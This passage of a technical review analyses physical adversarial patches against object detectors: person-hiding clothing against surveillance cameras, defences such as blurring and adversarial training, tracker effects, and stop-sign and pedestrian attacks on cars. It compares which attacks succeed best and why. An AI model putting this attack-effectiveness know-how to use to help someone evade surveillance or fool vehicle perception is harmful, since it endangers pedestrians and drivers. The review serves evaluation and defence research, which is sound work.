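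An attacker who knows about this step can use a low-contrast pattern, so the defence also includes adversarial training, which teaches a detector to resist faint disturbances. The table gives Faster R-CNN's AP for people when the attacker knows the defence and designs the pattern to defeat it.

| Attack | No defence | Blurring | Adversarial training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.21 | 96.34 | 95.96 | 96.12 |
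| Flat patch | 36.99 | 58.78 | 55.46 | 88.00 |
| Patch on a T-shirt | 8.93 | 60.16 | 9.59 | 62.04 |
| Pattern over all clothing | 0.21 | 15.86 | 29.08 | 70.08 |
| Camouflage clothing | 0.32 | 4.71 | 39.59 | 54.64 |

The combination did best against every attack, but how well it worked depended heavily on what the person wore. In the videos of the two outfits, AP rose to 100 with the combination and to at least 99 with adversarial training alone. Those outfits were made to fool an undefended detector, so the result is only weak evidence of how the defence would perform against clothing made to beat it.

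Blurring alone raised RF-DETR's AP under a flat person-hiding patch by 16.5 points, from 72.74 to 89.24. The paper includes no RF-DETR score without an attack or with a noise patch, so it isn't clear how much of the patch's damage the blurring repaired.

### What a defence tested on people can claim

All of these detector results come from attacks that hide people. The experiments on other classes used the ImageNet classifier ResNet-50, with patches covering 10% of the image to push the classifier towards one of five labels. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

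| Target label | Adversarial training | With blurring added |
|---|---|---|
| Tench (a fish) | 43.78 | 0.58 |
| Balloon | 67.16 | 21.26 |
| Umbrella | 68.46 | 12.50 |
| Throne | 24.20 | 0.14 |
| Teddy bear | 83.70 | 0.04 |

Blurring helped with every label, but more with some than others. "Teddy bear" had been the easiest label to produce, but with blurring it became the hardest, and "balloon" became the easiest. A patch that imitates a smooth balloon may not need as much strong detail as one that imitates fur, so the blurring step might miss more of the patch, but the researchers didn't test this.

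The five classes are the attack's target labels, not the classes of the objects being attacked. The experiment shows that the defence can stop a classifier from predicting a teddy bear that isn't there, but not that a detector with this defence would still detect a bus, a dog or a bicycle with a patch on it.

The defence may carry over to other objects to some extent, because the blurring step responds to strong detail wherever it occurs and contains nothing specific to people. But the researchers chose the threshold and the number of layers by measuring how well the detector found people under attack. They argue that mistakenly blurring a T-shirt with a bold print does little harm, because the detector doesn't need the print to recognise a person. That may not hold for a clock or a keyboard, whose surface detail probably matters more. Small objects are also at risk, because the coarser layers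 can pick up an object's whole outline and blur it away.

The defence lowered mAP on images without an attack from 0.374 to 0.349 across all COCO classes, on a strict measure that averages over several IoU thresholds. AP for people on clean INRIA images did not fall. The datasets and measures differ, so the COCO loss could still come partly from people in its harder photographs. The average drop of 2.5 points over 80 classes could also include a large drop for a few of them.

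Even for one victim class, a defence that works against one kind of attack may fail against another. With adversarial training, NAPGuard, an earlier defence that looks for patches, kept AP for people at 82.13 under the flat patch but at only 27.57 under the full clothing pattern. Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems*, call surveillance defences fragmented because they often fail on a different camera, distance or type of sensor. The class of object belongs on that list too. If a defence has been tested only on people, a wider claim about it requires tests against hiding attacks on other classes, made by attackers who know the defence.

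### A missed frame and a missed person

A surveillance camera records many frames of anyone who walks past, so a system can still catch a person whom its detector misses in most frames. With Thys and colleagues' best patch, the detector's recall was 26.46%. If every frame were an independent trial, the chance of escaping detection in all ten of ten frames would be $0.7354^{10}$, or about 5%. A system that raises an alarm at the first detection would then almost always catch the wearer.

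Consecutive frames of real video aren't independent. A person who stands still where the detector performs poorly may go undetected for minutes, while someone else may be detected from the start. An average success rate of 50% can therefore mean that every person wearing the patch goes undetected half the time or that half of them are never detected.

Many systems also track people by linking detections into a path over time. Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019) studied a standard tracker for self-driving cars in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*. At 30 frames per second, the tracker started a track after six frames of steady detection and deleted one only after 60 frames without a match. An attacker who wants to erase an existing track therefore has to fool the detector in 60 consecutive frames. Even if the attack succeeds 98% of the time in each frame, and frames are independent, the chance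 of succeeding in a given run of 60 is $0.98^{60}$, or about 30%.

The same rules make it easier to keep a track from starting than to erase one. If the detector finds a person in half of the frames, independently, the six detections in a row needed to start a track take an average of 126 frames, or about four seconds. If it finds the person in a quarter of the frames, the average wait is 5,460 frames, or about three minutes. So a patch that could almost never erase an existing track might still keep a new one from starting, at least with a tracker this strict. Surveillance trackers may use other settings, which would change these times.

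Attackers can also exploit tracking. Jia and colleagues removed the true box around a car and created a false one slightly to the side, which made the tracker infer that the car was moving in that direction. On 20 driving videos, fooling three consecutive frames this way succeeded nearly every time, compared with at most 25% of the time for attacks that only removed the box. An attack that moves boxes could therefore do serious damage even if it causes few missed detections.

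More recent work on people suggests that attacks can cause long gaps in detection. Huang and colleagues optimised adversarial clothing for unbroken runs of missed frames, and found that these runs disrupted trackers that depend on the detector. Dela Cruz and colleagues want tests to report how long a failure lasts and whether the system confuses one person with another. They also point out that many night-time systems combine ordinary and thermal cameras, so a test with an ordinary camera alone may be a poor guide to whether such a system would lose the person.

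## Road signs and pedestrians

In driving research, the victim class is usually something that could get someone hurt if the car missed it. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, attacked two American signs, STOP and the 25 mph speed limit. Missing a STOP sign can cause a crash at a junction, and 25 mph signs usually stand in residential and school areas, where children may be in the road. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* gives a similar reason for attacking only people: a car may hit a pedestrian it hasn't detected.

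Besides danger, the choice of sign depends on whether attacks transfer between detectors and whether the car can read the sign. Earlier physical attacks had transferred between detectors only for STOP and speed-limit signs. In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) altered only speed-limit signs because most commercial systems at the time could read no others. They report that their signs fooled a real car's production system as it drove past. Wang and colleagues tested four cars from 2023 or 2024, of which two could read STOP signs and three could read speed limits. A patch on a STOP sign would have no effect on the two cars that couldn't read STOP signs, however easy the sign was to hide.

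### Who would attack a car

An intruder benefits from hiding from a surveillance camera, but a pedestrian who hides from a car may get run over. Labarbarie, Chan-Hon-Tong and colleagues (2022) make this objection in *Benchmarking and deeper analysis of adversarial patch attack on object detectors* and describe a more plausible threat, a patch on a wall that stops a car from detecting pedestrians in the street. The victim class is still "person", but the patch endangers other people instead of the attacker.

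They tested three existing patches in this role against YOLOv2, using Pascal VOC photographs. Each patch sat in the top left corner, covered about 6% of the image and overlapped no objects of interest. The table gives AP for people, which was 76.13 without a patch.

| Patch | All detections counted | False detections on the patch ignored | Same, on a retrained YOLOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPatch | 71.42 | 75.01 | 75.25 |
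| Lee and Kolter's | 10.56 | 74.36 | 75.42 |
| Made to lower the "person" score | 59.36 | 59.47 | 75.55 |

The first column shows a large loss from Lee and Kolter's patch, but almost all of it came from false detections on the patch itself, and the patch hid hardly any real people. The patch that lowered the "person" score hid real people and lowered the detector's performance by nearly 17 points. Its effect almost disappeared on a detector with the same design but different weights. Moving it to the opposite corner reduced the loss to about 4 points.

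The attack with the more believable motive was also the weaker one, at least on this old detector. Altering a road sign is easier to explain, because the attacker can put the patch directly on the sign and doesn't have to be there when a car arrives.

### One patch for each kind of sign

Most experiments on signs use one or two designs. In *REAP*, Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022) built a test with 14,651 real signs in 8,433 street photographs from around the world. For every sign, they worked out how a flat patch would look from the camera's angle. They also adjusted the patch's colours to the light in the photograph, replacing each pixel value $P$ with $\alpha P + \beta$, where $\alpha$ sets the contrast and $\beta$ the brightness. They chose these methods because the results came closest to photographs they took of 11 real signs in four settings, with and without a printed patch.

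The original version sorts the signs into 11 groups by shape and size. A revision in August 2023 added a version with the 100 most common sign classes. In both, the attacker knows the detector's weights and makes one patch per class. The attacker uses 50 photographs per class in the 11-group version and five in the 100-class version. An attack succeeds if the detector finds a sign without the patch but misses or misclassifies it with the patch, so the results combine hiding and relabelling.

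The table shows the range across three undefended detectors: Faster R-CNN, the one-stage YOLOF and the transformer model DINO. The column for 100 classes includes signs that the detectors missed even without a patch.

| Patch | 100 classes: signs missed or misread (%) | 11 groups: attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4–19 | – |
| 10 × 10 inches | 15–34 | 28–39 |
| 10 × 20 inches | 22–43 | 38–56 |
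| Two of 10 × 20 inches | 50–73 | 82–86 |

Hingun and colleagues conclude that existing attacks fail on most signs. This is true of the smallest patch in both versions, but the largest patches succeeded on more than 80% of the signs in the 11-group version. For the smallest patch in that version, the paper's text also understates the increase in the share of missed signs, giving it as 8 to 12 percentage points when the table shows 23 to 32.

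If the variability argument were right and variety made a class hard to attack, the patches should have done better in the version with 100 classes. Each of those classes is much more uniform than a group such as "circle", which contains many different designs. The patches did worse, with the smallest adding only 11 to 18 percentage points to the share of missed signs. But the attacker had a tenth as many photographs per class, which may well explain the difference.

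### Why some shapes were easier

The success rate varies very widely around the averages. The next table gives the success rate of the 10-inch patch on each group, in percent. The second column is the share of the sign that the patch covers, calculated from the standard sizes that Hingun and colleagues assigned to the groups. For the diamonds, the calculation uses the listed dimensions as side lengths.

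| Sign group | Patch share | Faster R-CNN | YOLOF | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small rectangle | 23 | 62.0 | 80.1 | 49.5 |
| Triangle | 18 | 65.7 | 58.7 | 11.1 |
| Small diamond | 18 | 89.1 | 89.0 | 61.0 |
| Square | 18 | 80.1 | 65.6 | 92.3 |
| Circle | 15 | 26.2 | 25.4 | 23.8 |
| Pentagon | 10 | 26.0 | 41.4 | 18.1 |
| Upside-down triangle | 10 | 3.8 | 3.5 | 2.1 |
| Octagon | 9 | 27.7 | 18.6 | 2.0 |
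| Medium rectangle | 9 | 34.0 | 29.5 | 41.4 |
| Large diamond | 8 | 6.1 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| Large rectangle | 6 | 10.2 | 11.7 | 2.9 |

The share of the object's area that the patch covers explains much of the difference in success rates between groups. On Faster R-CNN and YOLOF, the success rate was above 58% for every group with at least 18% of the area covered and below 42% for every other group. The two diamond groups have the same outline, but the success rate on Faster R-CNN was 89.1% for the small diamonds and 6.1% for the large ones.

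Shape probably matters too. The patch covers about the same share of octagons, upside-down triangles and medium rectangles, but on DINO the attack succeeded on 2% of the octagons and upside-down triangles and 41% of the medium rectangles. The attack succeeds if the detector merely confuses a medium rectangle with a large one, but no other group is an octagon. When Hingun and colleagues covered whole signs with a patch, an adversarially trained DINO could often still tell the shape but confused groups that differ only in size.

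The octagons are stop signs, the usual victim class in attacks on road signs, but they weren't especially easy to attack. On Faster R-CNN, the patch succeeded on 27.7% of them, below the average of 39.2% for all groups. That average counts each group equally, although more than half of the signs are circles. Weighting the groups by size lowers it to about 32%.

Hingun and colleagues also ran the same attacks using a simpler method from many earlier studies, pasting one clean drawing of each sign onto random backgrounds. This made the attacks look far stronger. On Faster R-CNN, average success was 73.1% with drawings and 39.2% with real signs. For octagons, the rates were 97.5% and 27.7%, respectively.

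The groups also rank differently with drawings than with real signs. On Faster R-CNN, large rectangles were easier to attack than medium ones with drawings (84.8% against 50.8%) but harder with real signs (10.2% against 34.0%), so someone who used drawings to choose a victim class could pick the wrong one. Lighting accounts for part of the gap between drawings and real signs. When the researchers stopped matching the patch to the light in each photograph, the success rate rose by 14 points on Faster R-CNN and 23 on YOLOF.

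Another experiment comes close to measuring $G$, which is how much an attack loses by using a single pattern for a whole class. Against a Faster R-CNN with adversarial training, one patch per group succeeded on 5.1% of signs, and a separate patch for every sign succeeded on 16.0%. For DINO with the same defence, the rates were 0.1% and 2.7%. But the separate patches were also fitted to the angle and light of each photograph, so not all of the gap comes from differences between signs. The results aren't broken down by group, so we can't tell whether the gap is larger for groups whose signs vary more.

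### Four cars on a car-park roof

Wang and colleagues tested complete commercial systems rather than detectors alone, by driving four popular car models past printed signs on the roof of a parking structure. They used RP2, SIB and FTE, the three hiding attacks that had already transferred between detectors in physical tests. They had no access to the cars' software, so they made each attack on two detectors of their own, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN.

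Two of the cars recognize STOP signs and three recognize speed limit signs, with one car recognizing both. That makes five pairs of car and sign, and testing each pair with the three attacks and two source detectors gives 30 combinations. The researchers tested each combination on three drives. An attack succeeded if the car did not display the sign when the driver needed it.

Of the 30 combinations, 28 failed on every run and two succeeded on every run, so the overall success rate was 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for transfer to unfamiliar detectors. FTE did best in those papers, at 89.8%, and had fooled one unnamed commercial car, but it failed on all four cars here. Wang and colleagues had to rebuild the attacks because none of the code was public. Their versions matched or beat the originals, or came close, on the detectors they were made for, so poor copies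 are unlikely to explain the low success rate.

Both successful attacks were on STOP signs, against the same car, the one that reads both kinds of sign. One used RP2 with Faster R-CNN as the source, and the other used SIB with YOLOv5. That car read the 25 mph sign correctly in all six combinations. All six also failed against the other car that reads STOP signs.

STOP signs had two successes in 12 combinations, and speed limit signs had none in 18. This is weak evidence that STOP signs are easier to hide, because two successes placed at random among the 30 combinations would both fall on STOP signs about 15% of the time. The source detectors also learned the two signs from different datasets. Wang and colleagues suggest that the manufacturer may have tuned the system's accuracy differently for each sign, but they couldn't inspect it to check.

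### Systems that remember a sign

Three of the four cars kept a sign in memory until they had passed its position, however long that took, which makes signs harder to hide. The researchers parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, removed the sign and waited for up to a minute. When they then drove past the place where the sign had been, these three cars still responded as though it were there. An ordinary object tracker drops a missing object within about three seconds.

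With this kind of memory, a hiding attack has to work at every moment when the car could register the sign. A false-detection attack has to work only once. Suppose there are $m$ such moments during the approach, and the attack succeeds at moment $j$ with probability $p_j$. If the moments are independent,

$$P_{\text{hide}} = \prod_{j=1}^{m} p_j, \qquad P_{\text{false}} = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{m} (1 - p_j)$$

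If an attack works 90% of the time at each of ten independent moments, it hides a real sign throughout with probability $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. A false sign with the same success rate fails only if it fails all ten times, which has a probability of one in ten billion. Even a false sign that works 10% of the time at each moment would be stored in memory in about 65% of approaches.

The number of moments depends on speed. Wang and colleagues calculate it as

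$$m = \frac{d}{v\,t}$$

where $d$ is the distance over which the car can detect the sign, $v$ is its speed, and $t$ is the shortest time it needs to register the sign. For safety, they drove at only 5 mph. An approach with ten moments at 25 mph would have 50 at 5 mph, and the 35% chance of hiding the sign would drop to about 0.5%. So the slow test may have made hiding look harder than it would be in normal traffic.

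The moments in a real approach aren't independent, because a patch that fails from one distance will probably fail there every time. The two successful attacks worked on all three slow drives, which would be extremely unlikely if the moments were independent. The distance at which the patch is weakest usually matters most. The table shows how often, in percent, each attack hid a printed STOP sign outdoors from the detector it was made for. The last row estimates each attack's success against a system with memory, averaged over several speeds and values of $t$.

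| Distance | RP2 | SIB | FTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 m | 41.8 | 84.6 | 88.9 |
| 5–10 m | 10.0 | 56.6 | 57.1 |
| 10–15 m | 23.8 | 82.0 | 13.6 |
| 15–20 m | 65.4 | 99.2 | 3.1 |
| 20–25 m | 99.9 | 100 | 47.8 |
| 25–30 m | 100 | 100 | 74.5 |
| Average | 56.8 | 87.1 | 47.5 |
| With memory | 6.6 | 45.1 | 5.2 |

FTE hid the sign nearly nine times out of ten at close range, but the sign was almost always detected from 15 to 20 metres away. A car that stores earlier detections would have recorded the sign at that distance, so hiding it at close range would have been too late.

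Memory can also make inventing a sign more successful than hiding one. On single frames, SIB's hiding attack was about three times as successful as its false-detection attack. With memory, the estimated success rates are 45.1% for hiding a sign and 87.6% for inventing one, or 12.4% and 64.2% when the attacker doesn't know the detector's weights. But these figures come from a formula and academic detectors, and Wang and colleagues didn't show any false signs to the four cars.

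Whether relabelling succeeds depends on how the car stores sign readings, which the tests didn't establish. The attack has to work from far away if the car keeps its first reading of a speed-limit sign, but close to the sign if a later reading replaces the first.

Memory doesn't explain all the failed attacks, because the one car without it still resisted them all. That car recognized only STOP signs, and the patches probably didn't transfer to it.

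### Counting missed pedestrians

For pedestrians, the difficulty begins with what counts as a success. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* counts a person as hidden only if no predicted box touches them, since a car would probably still brake if it detected only part of a person. It then scores whole images:

$$\text{success rate} = \frac{\text{images in which at least one person is hidden}}{\text{images in which the detector found people without the patch}}$$

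The researchers argue that missing one pedestrian is dangerous however many others the car detects. They cite US rules on automatic emergency braking, under which a car must pass every required test.

The measure sets a strict standard for hiding a person, but it counts an image as a success if at least one person in it is hidden. If a patch hides each person independently with a probability of 20%, it succeeds on 20% of images with one person and 67% of images with five. The measure also gives the same weight to a distant figure on the pavement as to someone in front of the car, whereas the attack's loss function targets the largest person in each image, who is usually the closest.

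Attacks rank differently when measured by how often they hide someone than when measured by mAP. On YOLOv3, an earlier patch from the T-SEA method reduced mAP to 32.22, while one from the CAP method reduced it only to 54.59. Yet the CAP patch hid someone in 46.56% of images, compared with 36.16% for the T-SEA patch.

The study's own method, P3A, combines a box's scores and its overlap with the person, so the optimiser also works against partial boxes. The table gives image-level success rates (%) for a P3A patch made on YOLOv2, averaged over eight datasets, seven of them from driving.

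| Detector | Random patch | P3A patch |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 16.4 | 71.3 |
| YOLOv3 | 17.0 | 50.2 |
| YOLOv4 | 18.2 | 31.2 |
| YOLOv5 | 22.1 | 35.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | 23.1 | 47.5 |
| SSD | 18.2 | 49.5 |

A random patch hid at least one person in roughly a fifth of the images, so obstruction accounts for a large part of some results. On YOLOv4 and YOLOv5, the optimised patch added only about 13 percentage points over the random one. The same optimised patch succeeded in 42.2% of images on the newer RT-DETR2, 37.8% on YOLOv8 and 45.1% on YOLO11, but there is no random-patch result for comparison on these three detectors.

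The attack succeeded more often in driving scenes than on INRIA, the dataset used to make the patch. For the patch made on YOLOv2, the average success rate against other detectors was 27.5% on INRIA and 47.7% on the driving datasets. Pedestrians in driving images are often small, so detectors may miss them more easily whatever the patch's pattern. Images with more people also give the patch more chances to succeed. The study doesn't separate these effects.

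In a small physical test, a phone inside a car approaching at about 7 km/h filmed a pedestrian who stood still with the printed patch on their chest. YOLOv4-tiny, a small and older detector, missed the pedestrian for 2.3 consecutive seconds, starting when the car was about 4 metres away. The longest miss with any of three earlier patches was 0.4 seconds. The detector found the pedestrian reliably when a blank sheet of paper replaced the patch.

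At 7 km/h, a car travels about 4.5 metres in 2.3 seconds. At 50 km/h, it covers the last 4 metres in 0.3 seconds, and it would have had to start braking well before then. The test ran a detector on recorded video, so it doesn't show whether any car would have failed to stop. A system that stored the pedestrian's last detection for a few seconds might have kept track of the pedestrian throughout the gap in detection.

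### Pedestrians who imitate a stop sign

A pedestrian has a clearer motive for making a car stop. In *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) put patches on pedestrians' shirts to make a car detect a stop sign. This is a false-detection attack with "stop sign" as the target label, and the pedestrian only carries the patch. The researchers hid the pattern in a picture of a red camellia, which resembles a stop sign in colour and shape and worked better than a mountain scene.

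They made the patch on YOLOv5 and tested it in the driving simulator CARLA. A false stop sign matters only if the car obeys stop signs, and only one of the 27 driving systems they tried did so reliably. That system, Simlingo, uses a language model to interpret the camera image, and the researchers could read its descriptions. They removed the stop sign from a junction, placed pedestrians there, and counted how often the car came to a full stop for a stop sign that wasn't there. The table gives the number of stops in ten runs.

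| Shirts | One standing | One walking | Two standing | Two walking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Flower only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Flower with adversarial pattern | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

A single pedestrian never caused the car to stop, though the system often reported a stop sign. It reported one an average of 18.2 times per run when one standing pedestrian wore the adversarial shirt, 10.1 times with a plain shirt, and 19.2 times with the unaltered flower, so the adversarial pattern added nothing measurable to the flower in this case. The system also averaged 6 reports with nobody there, perhaps because it expected a sign at a junction.

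One obstacle was that a shirt is much smaller than a stop sign. The patch did stop the car when the researchers put it on a sign pole, and when they enlarged the pedestrian until the patch was as big as a real stop sign. So they split the picture between two pedestrians, whose shirts lined up from the camera's position to form one larger image.

When two pedestrians with the adversarial pattern stood still, the system averaged 25.8 false stop-sign reports per run, but the car never stopped. When two walked along at the car's speed, the average fell to 22.3, yet the car stopped in five of ten runs. The number of false reports therefore doesn't predict whether the car will stop. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues think that walking kept the pattern in view for longer, so the car slowed early and was more likely to stop at the junction. The system also reported fewer pedestrians when the pair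 walked, 1.6 per run instead of 8.3.

The adversarial pattern's contribution is less certain. Walking pairs stopped the car in five of ten runs with the pattern, three of ten with the plain flower and one of ten with ordinary shirts. Chance could easily explain the difference between five and three, and even the difference between five and one isn't statistically significant. On YOLOv5, the pattern had a success rate of 32.57%, compared with 0.66% for the flower alone, but most of that advantage seems to have been lost in the simulated car tests. The researchers note that somebody could wear such a flower on a shirt without intending to stop a car.

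The simulated car apparently needed many wrong readings in a row before it stopped, whereas a system with sign memory might need only one. The commercial cars could therefore be easier to fool with a false stop sign than Simlingo was, if the pattern transferred to their detectors. But Wang and colleagues recorded only which signs the cars displayed, and a car that displays a false sign doesn't necessarily brake.
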